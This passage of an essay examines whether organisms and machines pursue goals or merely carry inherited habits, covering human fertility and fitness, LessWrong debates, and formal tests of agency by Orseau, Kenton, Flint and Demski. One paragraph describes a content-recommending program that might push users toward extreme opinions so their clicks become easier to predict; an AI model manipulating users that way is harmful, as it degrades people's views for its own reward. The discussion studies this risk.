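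His most striking case is the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Bailey had known people to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men found it harder to obtain wives.

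The Efe smokers pursued tobacco with great persistence. Nothing in human history before farming had prepared people for a leaf that acts so directly on the brain. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to have a hidden benefit, which researchers would have to look for if they expected behaviour to maximise fitness. He suggests that they study what these drugs do to the brain instead.

He uses the phrase *environment of evolutionary adaptedness* for the particular features that a species' mechanisms evolved to deal with, not for a place such as an African savannah. Two kinds of monkey can therefore live in the same trees and have different environments in this sense. People's surroundings count as new if at least one relevant feature has moved outside its old range. Gravity and conditions in the womb have stayed within their old ranges, and people everywhere grow much the same bodies.

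Old mechanisms can also handle some new things. People get out of the way of trucks, even though nobody has an evolved truck detector, because an oncoming truck looks like a large object approaching fast.

A new environment can also change how a mechanism develops. Symons's example is pregnancy sickness. The biologist Margie Profet hypothesized that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo by putting the mother off foods that smell or taste of toxins. A few reports describe societies without pregnancy sickness, nearly all of which live on maize. Maize diets can leave people short of the vitamin niacin, and this might stop the response from developing. Symons treats the question as open.

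### Family size and descendants

Reproduction is the hardest test of the view that people maximise their fitness, because the number of children people have is so close to fitness itself. Fertility fell in most of Europe, North America and Australasia between 1880 and 1920, and later in much of Asia and Latin America. In many rich countries it then fell below the level needed for parents to replace themselves.

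Having fewer children does not necessarily lower parents' fitness. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) uses a model in which the number of children is the parents' income divided by what they invest in each child. If better-supported children later have more children, parents with a small family might have the most grandchildren.

It is easy to calculate how large this benefit would have to be:

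grandchildren = number of children × average number of children that each of them has

If a couple has four children and each of them has two, the couple will have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children can match that only if each child has four. Halving the number of children therefore reduces the number of grandchildren unless it at least doubles each child's fertility.

In 1995 Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues tested whether having a small family leads to more descendants, using interviews conducted between 1990 and 1993 with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from smaller families did get more education and earn more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer brothers and sisters. The fathers with the most children had the most grandchildren, so having a small family did not lead to more descendants, at least as far as grandchildren.

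The 2002 article tries to explain the result by inherited mechanisms. Among hunter-gatherers, all wealth is food that somebody eats. A better-fed woman conceives again sooner, so more food leads to more children without anyone having to decide to have them. Money and land are wealth outside the body. The hormones that control ovulation respond to nutrition and breastfeeding, but they can't detect a family's savings, just as Filan's liver can't detect its effect on his.

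According to Kaplan and colleagues, people also evolved to invest more in their children's learning when learning brings greater returns. This was useful for foragers, whose skills took many years to master. In an economy where wages depend on education, this tendency leads parents to spend more and more on each child and to want fewer children. Adults also spend longer in education and take longer to choose a partner. Some then have fewer children than they wanted, because fertility falls with age. With effective contraception, few couples have more than they wanted.

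Kaplan and colleagues report a good deal of support for this account from a national American survey and the Albuquerque interviews, but they say these weren't decisive tests because they had done some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses. So the evidence that people fail to maximise descendants is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why.

### Counting children to find adaptations

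Symons gives several reasons why numbers of offspring can't be used as evidence that a behaviour is an adaptation. Some anthropologists had hoped to use them this way, reasoning that if men who do something have more children than men who don't, selection may have shaped them to do it.

It is often unnecessary to count offspring to tell what a trait evolved to do. The lens of the eye is plainly built to focus light, and knowing how many children people with blurred vision have couldn't make this any more or less certain.

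Counting young can also give the wrong answer. Symons's example is fever, which may help mammals fight infection. Suppose that 80 animals in a group of 100 stay healthy and leave four young each. Of the 20 that catch an infection, 15 run a fever and leave three young each, and five don't and leave one each. Fever triples the number of young an infected animal leaves. But the animals with a fever average 3 young, and all the animals without one, including the healthy ones, average (80 × 4 + 5 × 1) / 85, or about 3.8. A biologist who only counted young would conclude that fever is harmful.

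A real advantage may also be too small to detect. Suppose a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rival, and offspring are exact copies of their parents. The ratio of the variant to its rival then grows by 1% each generation, so the variant goes from 1% of the population to 99% in a little over 920 generations. That is fast by evolutionary standards, but no study of a few hundred families could detect the 1% difference. Such studies also tend to omit individuals who died young. In addition, a trait may owe its present success to an effect it wasn't selected for.

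The argument was partly aimed at Paul Turke, who had defended counting offspring. One of Turke's examples was a study by John and Stamati Crook of Tibetans among whom several men may share a wife. The Crooks concluded that this kind of marriage promotes fitness in certain conditions. Symons objects that those conditions include landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which has existed long enough to shape a human mechanism. At most, the numbers might lead to a new hypothesis about human psychology, and the Crooks didn't propose one.

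Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits its surroundings, had a reply. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that behaviour affects fitness now, and that a biological explanation should refer to those effects and not to advantages in the distant past. Robin Dunbar argued a year later that the variety of human societies comes from one rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, which leads to different behaviour in different circumstances. Turke suggested that people might manage this even in conditions nobody has met before, because consciousness lets them imagine how a social situation will develop and choose accordingly.

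Flexible behaviour can track fitness. Kaplan and colleagues note that many birds adjust the number of eggs they lay as conditions change, in ways that tend to maximise surviving young. Among the Kipsigis of rural Kenya, whose economy changed greatly in the twentieth century, differences in the bridewealth men pay have fitted the predictions of a model of fitness-maximising choice. The biologist Richard Alexander claimed only that culture follows the interests of the genes more closely than we might have imagined.

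These findings are hard to use as evidence against Tooby and Cosmides, who expect behaviour to be adaptive wherever new conditions resemble the old ones. Food supplies have always varied from year to year, so birds could have evolved a response to that variation. A Kipsigis man who pays more for one bride than another may be responding to features that mattered to men long before there was a market for cattle. The flexibility comes from a mechanism that links certain cues to certain behaviour, and the mechanism is reliable across the range of conditions in which it evolved.

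Symons thinks that Dunbar's single rule couldn't produce behaviour at all, just as a chess program couldn't play if it contained only the instruction "win". A working program also needs some way to find moves that lead to winning, and an animal needs some way to discover what leads to more offspring. He also finds little content in the claim that people have a general ability to behave adaptively. If behaviour were adaptive, something in the brain would have produced it, but the claim doesn't specify what.

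Symons is right that counting children can't identify an adaptation, but it can still be evidence against the claim that people maximise their fitness, and he uses it that way. Most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could. He says they know they could have more because everybody knows of some couple with ordinary means and a very large family, but few people copy such couples.

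### Do some people maximise their fitness?

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in the post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly give up inclusive fitness for other things they value. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with something that would be better at, for example, guiding them to safe places with plenty of food. Most would refuse. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, because they would value the enjoyment only as a means to it.

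A reply, now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, argued that a minority of people do optimise for fitness, choosing partners purely for their health and promise as parents and turning down careers that would leave no room for a family. It also suggested that Soares's offer sounded bad because it involved brain surgery by a stranger, and that most people would take a pill that made healthy food delicious and unhealthy food horrible.

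People would probably take the pill, but not necessarily to have more children. One commenter said he would take it to lose weight and live longer, and that having more children hadn't crossed his mind. Health serves so many goals that choosing it reveals little about which of them a person has. A useful case has to separate reproductive fitness from everything that usually goes with it, and the commenters soon found some cases that did.

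One participant in the discussion suggested that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would start donating to sperm banks the day he learned they existed, and would donate constantly, under a dozen false identities if necessary. The writer of the post mentioned a fertility doctor who had secretly used his own sperm on patients. The essayist Gwern answered that none of the doctors he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring, though they could have paid for a dozen surrogate mothers over a lifetime, which would have required no special skill.

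The writer then withdrew the claim and explained that she had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student can be optimising for grades even if she spends one evening a week with her boyfriend. This is a fair point about language, and it matters here too, since people can pursue a goal imperfectly. But the example of sperm banks shows more than occasional lapses, because hardly anyone looks for new ways to spread their genes, even when the ways are cheap and legal.

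She also held her original view because her sense of identity had changed during her first pregnancy, when she began to feel like part of an organism that extends over generations. A commenter pointed out that someone pursuing inclusive fitness would already have felt this way about her relatives. A first cousin shares an eighth of her genes by recent descent and a child shares half, so four cousins should matter to her as much as one child. Her feelings sounded more like a mother's love for her child, which pregnancy triggers. Selection may have favoured that love because it spread genes, but as the commenter says, this doesn't make spreading genes her reason for loving her child.

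Others in these debates argue that success should be judged by the species rather than the individual. Even if no single person maximises fitness, they say, our species grew from a rare ape to more than eight billion people, so large brains have done extremely well by the standard of natural selection. Symons reports a similar remark from Tooby himself, that people since the invention of farming can't have behaved too badly by this measure, because their numbers have grown so much.

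Population growth shows that evolved mechanisms don't always fail in new conditions, but it doesn't show what anybody was pursuing. Much of the recent growth happened because fewer children died, even as couples in many countries were having fewer of them. Parents wanted their children to live, and clean water and vaccines helped. We also can't tell from the total population which quantity people are supposed to be maximising, because copies of DNA and numbers of healthy, loved children have mostly increased together, just as speed and colour went together in the greenish livers. When contraception and sperm banks separate the two, people mostly choose by what they want for themselves and their children.

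### Goals that selection did not have

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes, produced brains that invent condoms. An engineer could imagine a simpler creature that wanted only inclusive fitness and worked out everything else from that goal. It would eat because eating helps it reproduce, and give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping.

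An animal that tried to pursue inclusive fitness would need to know a great deal about it to do well. Biologists worked out the concept only in the twentieth century, and they are still discovering what affects it. Yudkowsky grants that genes could in principle have supplied this knowledge as well, but selection works by small improvements, so it couldn't replace an existing brain with one designed from scratch.

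Animals learned from immediate rewards, such as the taste of sweet fruit, long before any of them could plan. Selection had made these experiences rewarding because they tended to lead to reproduction, often through many intermediate steps.

When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned for things that already felt rewarding. They could work out how to reach apples at the top of a tree without knowing why apples tasted good. The many rewards included food, sex, status, friendship, curiosity and love for one's children. Yudkowsky describes these as splinters of what had been a single standard.

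The account is speculative about the order of events in the brain, and he doesn't offer experiments to support it. But it does explain how a person can have a goal that selection never had. Suppose a couple want sex but no more children, so they use contraception. If one method fails or becomes unavailable, they look for another, which makes them optimisers in the full sense. Selection explains why they want sex, since ancestors who wanted it left more descendants. But the couple act on the want itself, and their plan prevents the effect that led selection to favour it. Nothing in them resists the plan, because sex is pleasant whether or not it could lead to a birth.

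New conditions also change which traits selection favours. The withdrawn post predicted that people who strongly want children will become more common, now that desire for sex alone no longer produces many children. This could well happen if the strength of that want is partly heritable. The commenter who had discussed maternal love doubted that selection would produce people who pursue fitness as such, since the idea is too abstract for genes to build in directly. He thought selection might instead favour people who readily attach themselves to communities with large families, such as the Amish. Their descendants would have many children for the sake of the community or the children, and would also be adaptation-executers.

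## Tests that tell pursuit from inherited fit

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* starts from the laws of physics and the thing's materials. The *design stance* starts from what the thing is for. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it contains springs or a chip. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and asks what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. A farmer takes this stance when expecting a fox to return tonight because it wants a hen and has found the gap in the fence.

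A doctor can take any of the three stances towards a liver and predict that it will break down the alcohol in a glass of wine. The prediction follows from the chemistry of its enzymes. It also follows from assuming that the liver is working properly, since clearing alcohol is part of its job, or from assuming that the liver wants clean blood. Because all three predictions agree, we can't tell whether the liver pursues anything by observing that it clears alcohol.

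On Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. That would seem to include a falling stone, since we can predict where it ends up by saying it "wants" to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) reply in *Agents and Devices* that this desire doesn't by itself explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. So we should ask whether the intentional stance predicts better than other ways of explaining the behavior.

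### Comparing a device with an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A *device* description specifies how a system responds directly to its inputs, and an *agent* description specifies a goal the system acts to reach. Their calculation leaves out the design stance, which suits a liver best.

A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that gives a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves for each, there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. An agent description names one of the balloons and predicts that the triangle will take a shortest route to it. Both kinds of description allow for some mistakes.

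The calculation averages over all the tables to get the probability of the observed track if the triangle is a device, and over all the balloons to get its probability if the triangle is an agent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | track) = P(track | agent) / (P(track | agent) + P(track | device))

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities on the right, so a lower score means a better prediction.

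| Track | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

Each point of difference is a factor of about 2.7. For running in circles the difference is 19.47, so the device description made the track nearly 300 million times more probable. For the magenta balloon the difference is 6.85 the other way, a factor of about 940, and the probability that the triangle is an agent comes to 99.9%. (For wall following, the paper also prints a final probability that corresponds to a gap of about 17 points, not 25, but the device wins either way.)

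The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent description still fit better, because the balloon is hard to get to and simple reactions are unlikely to lead there. When the triangle follows walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its moves much better than any of the four available goals, although an observer might say the triangle wants to avoid walls.

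The formula always divides the whole probability between device and agent, so it cannot give "neither" as a result, even when another description does better than both. On the random track, for example, treating all four moves as equally likely each time gives a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the score of either description.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device description scored 64.49 and an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its score improved to 30.30, and the triangle looked like an agent. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

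The result also depends on which programs count as devices. If the observer counts every possible program, some of them are planners with a goal written in. Including the planner lengthens a description by a fixed amount, so an agent description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than that amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit.

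The test can also mistake a very simple device for an agent. Suppose the triangle moves right 20 times along a corridor with a balloon at the end, and no other balloon lies that way. Their formulas give:

- Agent: 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84
- Device: 6 / (21 × 22 × 23) = 1/1,771

The track favors the agent description by about 21 to 1, and a longer corridor would increase that ratio. But a clockwork toy pointed down the corridor would leave exactly the same track.

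### A goal for every behaviour

Watching the toy in other corridors would help, but even complete knowledge of its behaviour wouldn't by itself show whether it pursues a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment, and an event in it to count as success, for which the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of at least one success. The environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes.

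It has been proved that for every deterministic system there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. One example is an environment where the system loses all chance of success if it does anything other than what it actually does. Even a rock can be interpreted this way, as lying still because it believes that moving would make success impossible.

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for Orseau's approach, since acting optimally for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. A defender of the approach can reply that the observer should give contrived goals very little weight. That seems right, but the verdict then depends largely on which goals the observer judges to be contrived. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't rank one reading above another, although Dennett thought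 the intentional stance was much more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computing power.

Their framework also shows how hard it is to infer an agent's goal without knowing its beliefs. Suppose a woman's first attempt at something works nine times out of ten, but she can't tell whether it did. If it worked, pulling lever A would bring a second success. If it failed, pulling lever B would bring a first. She should pull B if she just wants at least one success, because A helps only if she already has one, but she should pull A if she wants as many as possible, because the first attempt probably worked. So if she pulls B, she may care only about succeeding once, or she may want as many successes as possible and think the first attempt failed.

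### Moving the cheese

An experimenter can learn more by choosing a possible goal and changing how the system's actions affect that goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their *policy* if their actions had different consequences. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves as it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

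- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten:

- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70

A clockwork mouse that always goes right used to get the cheese 70% of the time and now gets it 30%. A mouse that has learned about the change goes left and gets the cheese 70% of the time again.

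The experimenter can also change the ice. If the mouse slips three times out of four and the cheese is usually on the right, its best choice is to go left. If the experimenter changes both the ice and the cheese, going right is best again. A mouse that switched sides whenever something was different would fail this last version.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for example over many trials. If someone secretly moves the cheese once, even a perfectly rational mouse will go the wrong way, so the wrong turn proves little.

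Kenton and colleagues also separate a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. Suppose the mouse now gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it still adjusts to changes in the ice, it cares about being in a particular square; otherwise, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

The method provably finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way. The experimenter also has to choose what to measure. If the model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the method will label the position as the goal.

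### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops below 20, the thermostat's action changes because the same policy now turns the heater on.

If somebody replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on at 18 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, according to Kenton and colleagues. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would probably have built a thermostat with the opposite rule, so the thermostat together with its creation process passes the test. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

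This is true of the thermostat and its designers together, but the designers do all the adapting. Once the thermostat is installed and the designers have moved on to other jobs, anyone predicting what it will do next winter needs to assess the thermostat alone.

That verdict is also a little harsh, since a thermostat, unlike a rock, counteracts open windows, draughts and cold nights. In the terms used here, it pursues a temperature when something disturbs the room, but not when the heater is changed. Pursuit can be narrow, so a useful answer specifies which changes the system can cope with.

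Leaving out the creation process is sometimes a mistake. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content and might push users towards extreme opinions because their clicks would then be easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. But engineers commonly build such models from records of how people reacted in the past. If recommendations began to change people's opinions differently, the records would change, then the model, and then the program's policy. So the whole arrangement may adapt to its influence on users, even though the program's reward seems to rule this out.

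### Testing the liver for three goals

A liver adjusts to what is in the blood. People who take barbiturates (a type of sedative) for weeks start to clear them faster, because the drugs cause liver cells to make more of the enzymes that break them down. This adjustment resembles a thermostat's response to an open window.

We can test whether the liver pursues a low level of toxins by looking at a case where breaking down a substance produces something more toxic. Methanol, an alcohol found in some antifreeze and in badly made spirits, does fairly little harm itself, but the liver turns it into formic acid, which can blind or kill. The liver uses the same enzymes on methanol as on ordinary alcohol, and doctors have to give a drug that blocks them. One poisoning gives a liver little chance to learn, but as far as anyone knows, it has no way to detect that formic acid is worse than methanol.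 So the liver pursues low levels of some substances, over a limited range, and fails when breaking them down does harm.

Transplant patients provide a test for a different target, *survival*. After a liver transplant, a patient takes a drug such as tacrolimus to stop the immune system attacking the new organ. The new liver breaks the drug down, even though both the liver and the patient would be safer if it didn't, so doctors have to measure the drug's level in the blood and adjust the dose.

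*Income* is the easiest target to rule out, because the blood reaching a liver would carry no information about a sickness benefit or the fortune offered in the medical trial.

In ordinary life, all three goals predict a liver that works normally. Orseau's formula, like Oesterheld's, therefore can't tell them apart without evidence from cases like methanol and tacrolimus, where the goals predict different behavior.

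The verdict changes if we include natural selection, the process that created the liver. Over many generations, livers can adapt to a new poison in the animals' food. But if clearing the poison made no difference to how many young the animals left, selection would stop responding to how well livers cleared it. By the rule that separates means from ends, low toxin levels would be a means and leaving descendants the end. So including selection gives us a goal that the liver has no way of detecting, rather than evidence that the liver wants clean blood. Even treating descendants as selection's goal overstates what selection does, since it doesn't always find the best response and can lower mean fitness, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

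### Where the two tests disagree

The frozen network in this comparison is the policy network from AlphaGo, a program the AI company DeepMind built to play Go. "Frozen" means its training has finished. The network chooses strong moves without looking ahead.

| System | Device or agent, for Orseau and colleagues | Adapts alone, for Kenton and colleagues | Adapts with its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
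| Rock | Device | No | No, unless someone chose it for a job |
| Thermostat | Nearly a tie | No | Yes |
| Frozen Go network | Agent | Not in general | Yes |
| Person | Agent | Yes | Yes |

Orseau and colleagues discuss the rock, the thermostat and the network informally, without calculating scores. The two descriptions of the thermostat nearly tie because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A person isn't one of their examples, but people's behaviour is usually much easier to describe by goals than by reactions.

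Kenton and colleagues describe a case that can still be a problem for their approach, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as possible, so a test based only on its actual behaviour might classify it as an agent, even though it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They add that compressing a system's behaviour into a goal doesn't work when the system has only a few options, because a single choice between left and right already has a very short description.

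The real disagreement is over the network. Its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. But suppose the players agree that whoever has *less* territory wins. A person would play differently from the first move. The network would presumably go on surrounding territory and lose. (A frozen network could pass if its inputs told it about the new rule and its training had taught it what to do with that information.)

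Each verdict is useful for a different purpose. An opponent in an ordinary game should treat the network as trying to win, because it will respond to whatever she does, but someone who plans to use it for a different game should treat it as a set of habits learned in training.

### Whole systems and their borders

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint looks for a whole system that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, and keeps doing so after disturbances along the way. This test avoids the question of which part of the system is the agent.

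One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², where x is its current guess. With his settings, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and eventually 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

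From −1 the program goes to −1.41421, and from 100 its guesses grow without limit, so Flint isn't quite right that any starting number will do. But both results fit his broader claim that every optimising system has a boundary beyond which it stops returning to its target.

His definition excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts and stays inside the bottle, and a drop moved outside has no tendency to return. It also excludes billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if a player nudges one. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts, but only weakly. A robot that makes sure the ball gets to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. Like the robot with the vase, this robot is also *retargetable* by a tiny change to its memory, while no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else by itself.

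The ball shows why this definition is too broad to test for pursuit. Gravity and the shape of the valley bring it down, and it would also roll to a new low point if somebody dug one. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent. Retargetability doesn't obviously help them find it, since changing almost anything in a system changes the outcome.

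Their own method can give one answer for a system's parts and another for the whole. In a common type of learning program, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly. Neither part has reward as its goal, but the pair, as one system, does try to influence the reward. This suggests that Flint was too quick to say that questions about a system's parts have no answer in general, although the answer may depend on how finely we divide the system.

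Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers create agents by deciding where their borders are. She counts a system as goal-directed whenever many starting states lead to few final ones. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules pass only from right to left. The molecules all end up on the left wherever they start, so an observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas wants to shrink. If the observer includes the demon, the apparent goal disappears, because the information about where each molecule started has only moved into the demon's memory.

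Her definition would count a gas as goal-directed, so it requires much less than pursuit does. But she sensibly advises observers to vary the starting point and the traffic before concluding that a car is self-driving, since a car that reaches its destination once may not be. And if the demon stopped working for a while, anyone who predicted the gas's behavior by assuming it had a goal of shrinking would make mistakes during that time.

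### Searching and steering

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimisation into two types. *Selection* tries options, scores them and keeps a good one, like a program that tests thousands of wing designs. *Control* gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly every possible route and then choose the best, so it has to correct its course on the way.

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally. Demski doesn't think this is obviously the right choice, because it excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. He compares a range of cases:

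- Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or moving parts.
- Thermostats sense one thing and correct it.
- Plants are like very complex thermostats, but have no apparent target written anywhere inside them.
- Guided missiles may use a simple model of the world and steer by formulas.
- Chess programs control a game by searching through possible moves.

He thinks that systems begin to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program.

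Whether a system searches may affect how it copes with new conditions. In a comment on the post, someone who had worked on the paper with Hubinger guessed that a searching system would still choose options that score well by its own objective, while a controller might stop working. The commenter had little confidence in this, and Demski's post gives a good reason for doubt, which is that a search can do only as well as its model of the world allows. If the rules of chess change but a program's model still has the old ones, the program will choose moves that suit the old rules, however carefully it searches.

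The main difficulty with Demski's distinction between selection and control is that natural selection, one of his examples of selection, doesn't fit his description well. A commenter pointed out that natural selection can only modify what already exists, that the value of a variant depends on what has evolved around it, and that every generation counts, not just the last. Demski wonders whether selection and control are two ways of analysing things rather than two kinds of thing. A chess program is a controller to its opponent and a selector to a programmer studying how it compares moves.

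### Two evolved brains

Researchers can examine every part of a simulated creature's brain. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, discusses simulated creatures called animats, which live in a small digital world where blocks fall one at a time. An animat can move left or right, and its fitness is the number of size 1 blocks it catches plus the number of size 3 blocks it avoids. Its brain has at most eight parts (two sensors, two motors and four others) and starts with no connections. After 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats with perfect scores.

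The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits these animats perfectly. It is also the rule the program used to select them, so the fit doesn't show that anything in the brain represents the goal. Larger animats evolved for a similar task held only about 0.6 bits about their surroundings beyond what their sensors were registering at the time, which is less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Albantakis also warns that information an observer can extract from a brain may play no part in what the brain does.

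Albantakis looks instead at how the parts of an animat's brain affect one another. In six of the 13 perfect strains, the connections formed loops. In the others, signals travelled only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. According to integrated information theory, which is mainly a theory of consciousness, only a network with feedback can form a single entity with a border of its own. She argues that we need to know whether a brain forms such an entity before we can say whether goals mean anything to the animat itself.

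This conclusion depends on a highly disputed theory. It also separates systems that may behave identically, since she accepts that a network without loops could in principle perform any task if it had enough parts. Loops may still be useful in practice. The animats evolved more integrated brains when they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid those of sizes 4 and 5, a task that takes more memory.

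Neither type of brain would pass the mouse's test on its own. Suppose the program began to reward animats for catching large blocks and avoiding small ones. The blocks would look the same to their sensors as before, and the animats receive no other information. An animat with a perfect score under the old rule would therefore behave as it had before and get every block wrong. The errors would continue until selection produced descendants with different brains.

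## Checking that the claimed history is true

The animats' history is easy to know, because the program that bred them could record every generation. Biologists who study a living animal usually have only the animal, its relatives and perhaps some fossils. They have to infer which of its ancestors left more young and why, and they can invent a selective history for a trait as easily as a goal.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought that their colleagues accepted such histories far too readily. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, start with the example of St Mark's in Venice. Its dome rests on round arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, a *spandrel*. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, and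 the design narrows towards the bottom just as the space does. According to Gould and Lewontin, putting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, and the artists simply used them. But the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them.

Daniel Dennett later argued that the builders had other ways to fill those corners and may have chosen this one because it gave the mosaics a good surface. If so, the claim that the shape was a by-product needed checking too.

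### One story after another

Biologists often start by dividing an organism into traits and asking what each one is for. Gould and Lewontin object that some of these traits may not be separate things. The human chin, for example, results from an interaction between two areas of growth in the jaw, so selection may never have acted on "the chin". If a part looks badly designed, biologists can call it a compromise that benefits the whole animal, and then even poor design seems to be evidence of selection.

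A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it get up. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

They mainly complain that when one adaptive story fails, biologists look for another and rarely consider a different type of explanation. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the males were away finding food. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their mates. By the third, they attacked the dummy much less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before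 the eggs are laid, so selection would favour jealousy then.

Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had recognised the dummy from earlier trials. Barash could have checked this by showing a male the dummy for the first time after his mate had laid, but he didn't. When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates at any stage. The researchers proposed that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male who drove his mate away might not find another. They concluded that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

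The second story might be true, and somebody could test it by counting unmated females. But if the theory fits whatever the males do, the males' behaviour is no evidence for it.

### Drift, by-products and other alternatives

*Genetic drift* is a change in how common gene variants are, caused by luck in which animals breed and which genes they pass on. It matters most in small populations. Suppose two variants are equally common, and each copy of the better one raises fitness by 1%. In a population of 50 breeding animals, the worse variant has about a 27% chance of eventually replacing the better one, according to a standard formula. With 1,000 animals, the chance is about two in a billion. As a rule of thumb, selection reliably outweighs drift only if the population size times the advantage is well above 1.

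Drift also eliminates most useful mutations soon after they appear, because only one animal carries each of them at first. A mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading through the population. So a biologist can't conclude that a trait evolved merely from the fact that it would have been useful.

Another possibility is that a trait arose as a by-product of changes in another trait. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, brain size increases with body size to a power of about 0.2 to 0.4. In experiments that selected mice for body size alone, brain size followed with a power of 0.35, so doubling the body increases the brain by about 27%. We therefore don't need a separate advantage of having that size of brain to explain the pattern, although Gould had once tried to explain it by selection.

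Gould and Lewontin add some cases in which selection and good fit come apart:

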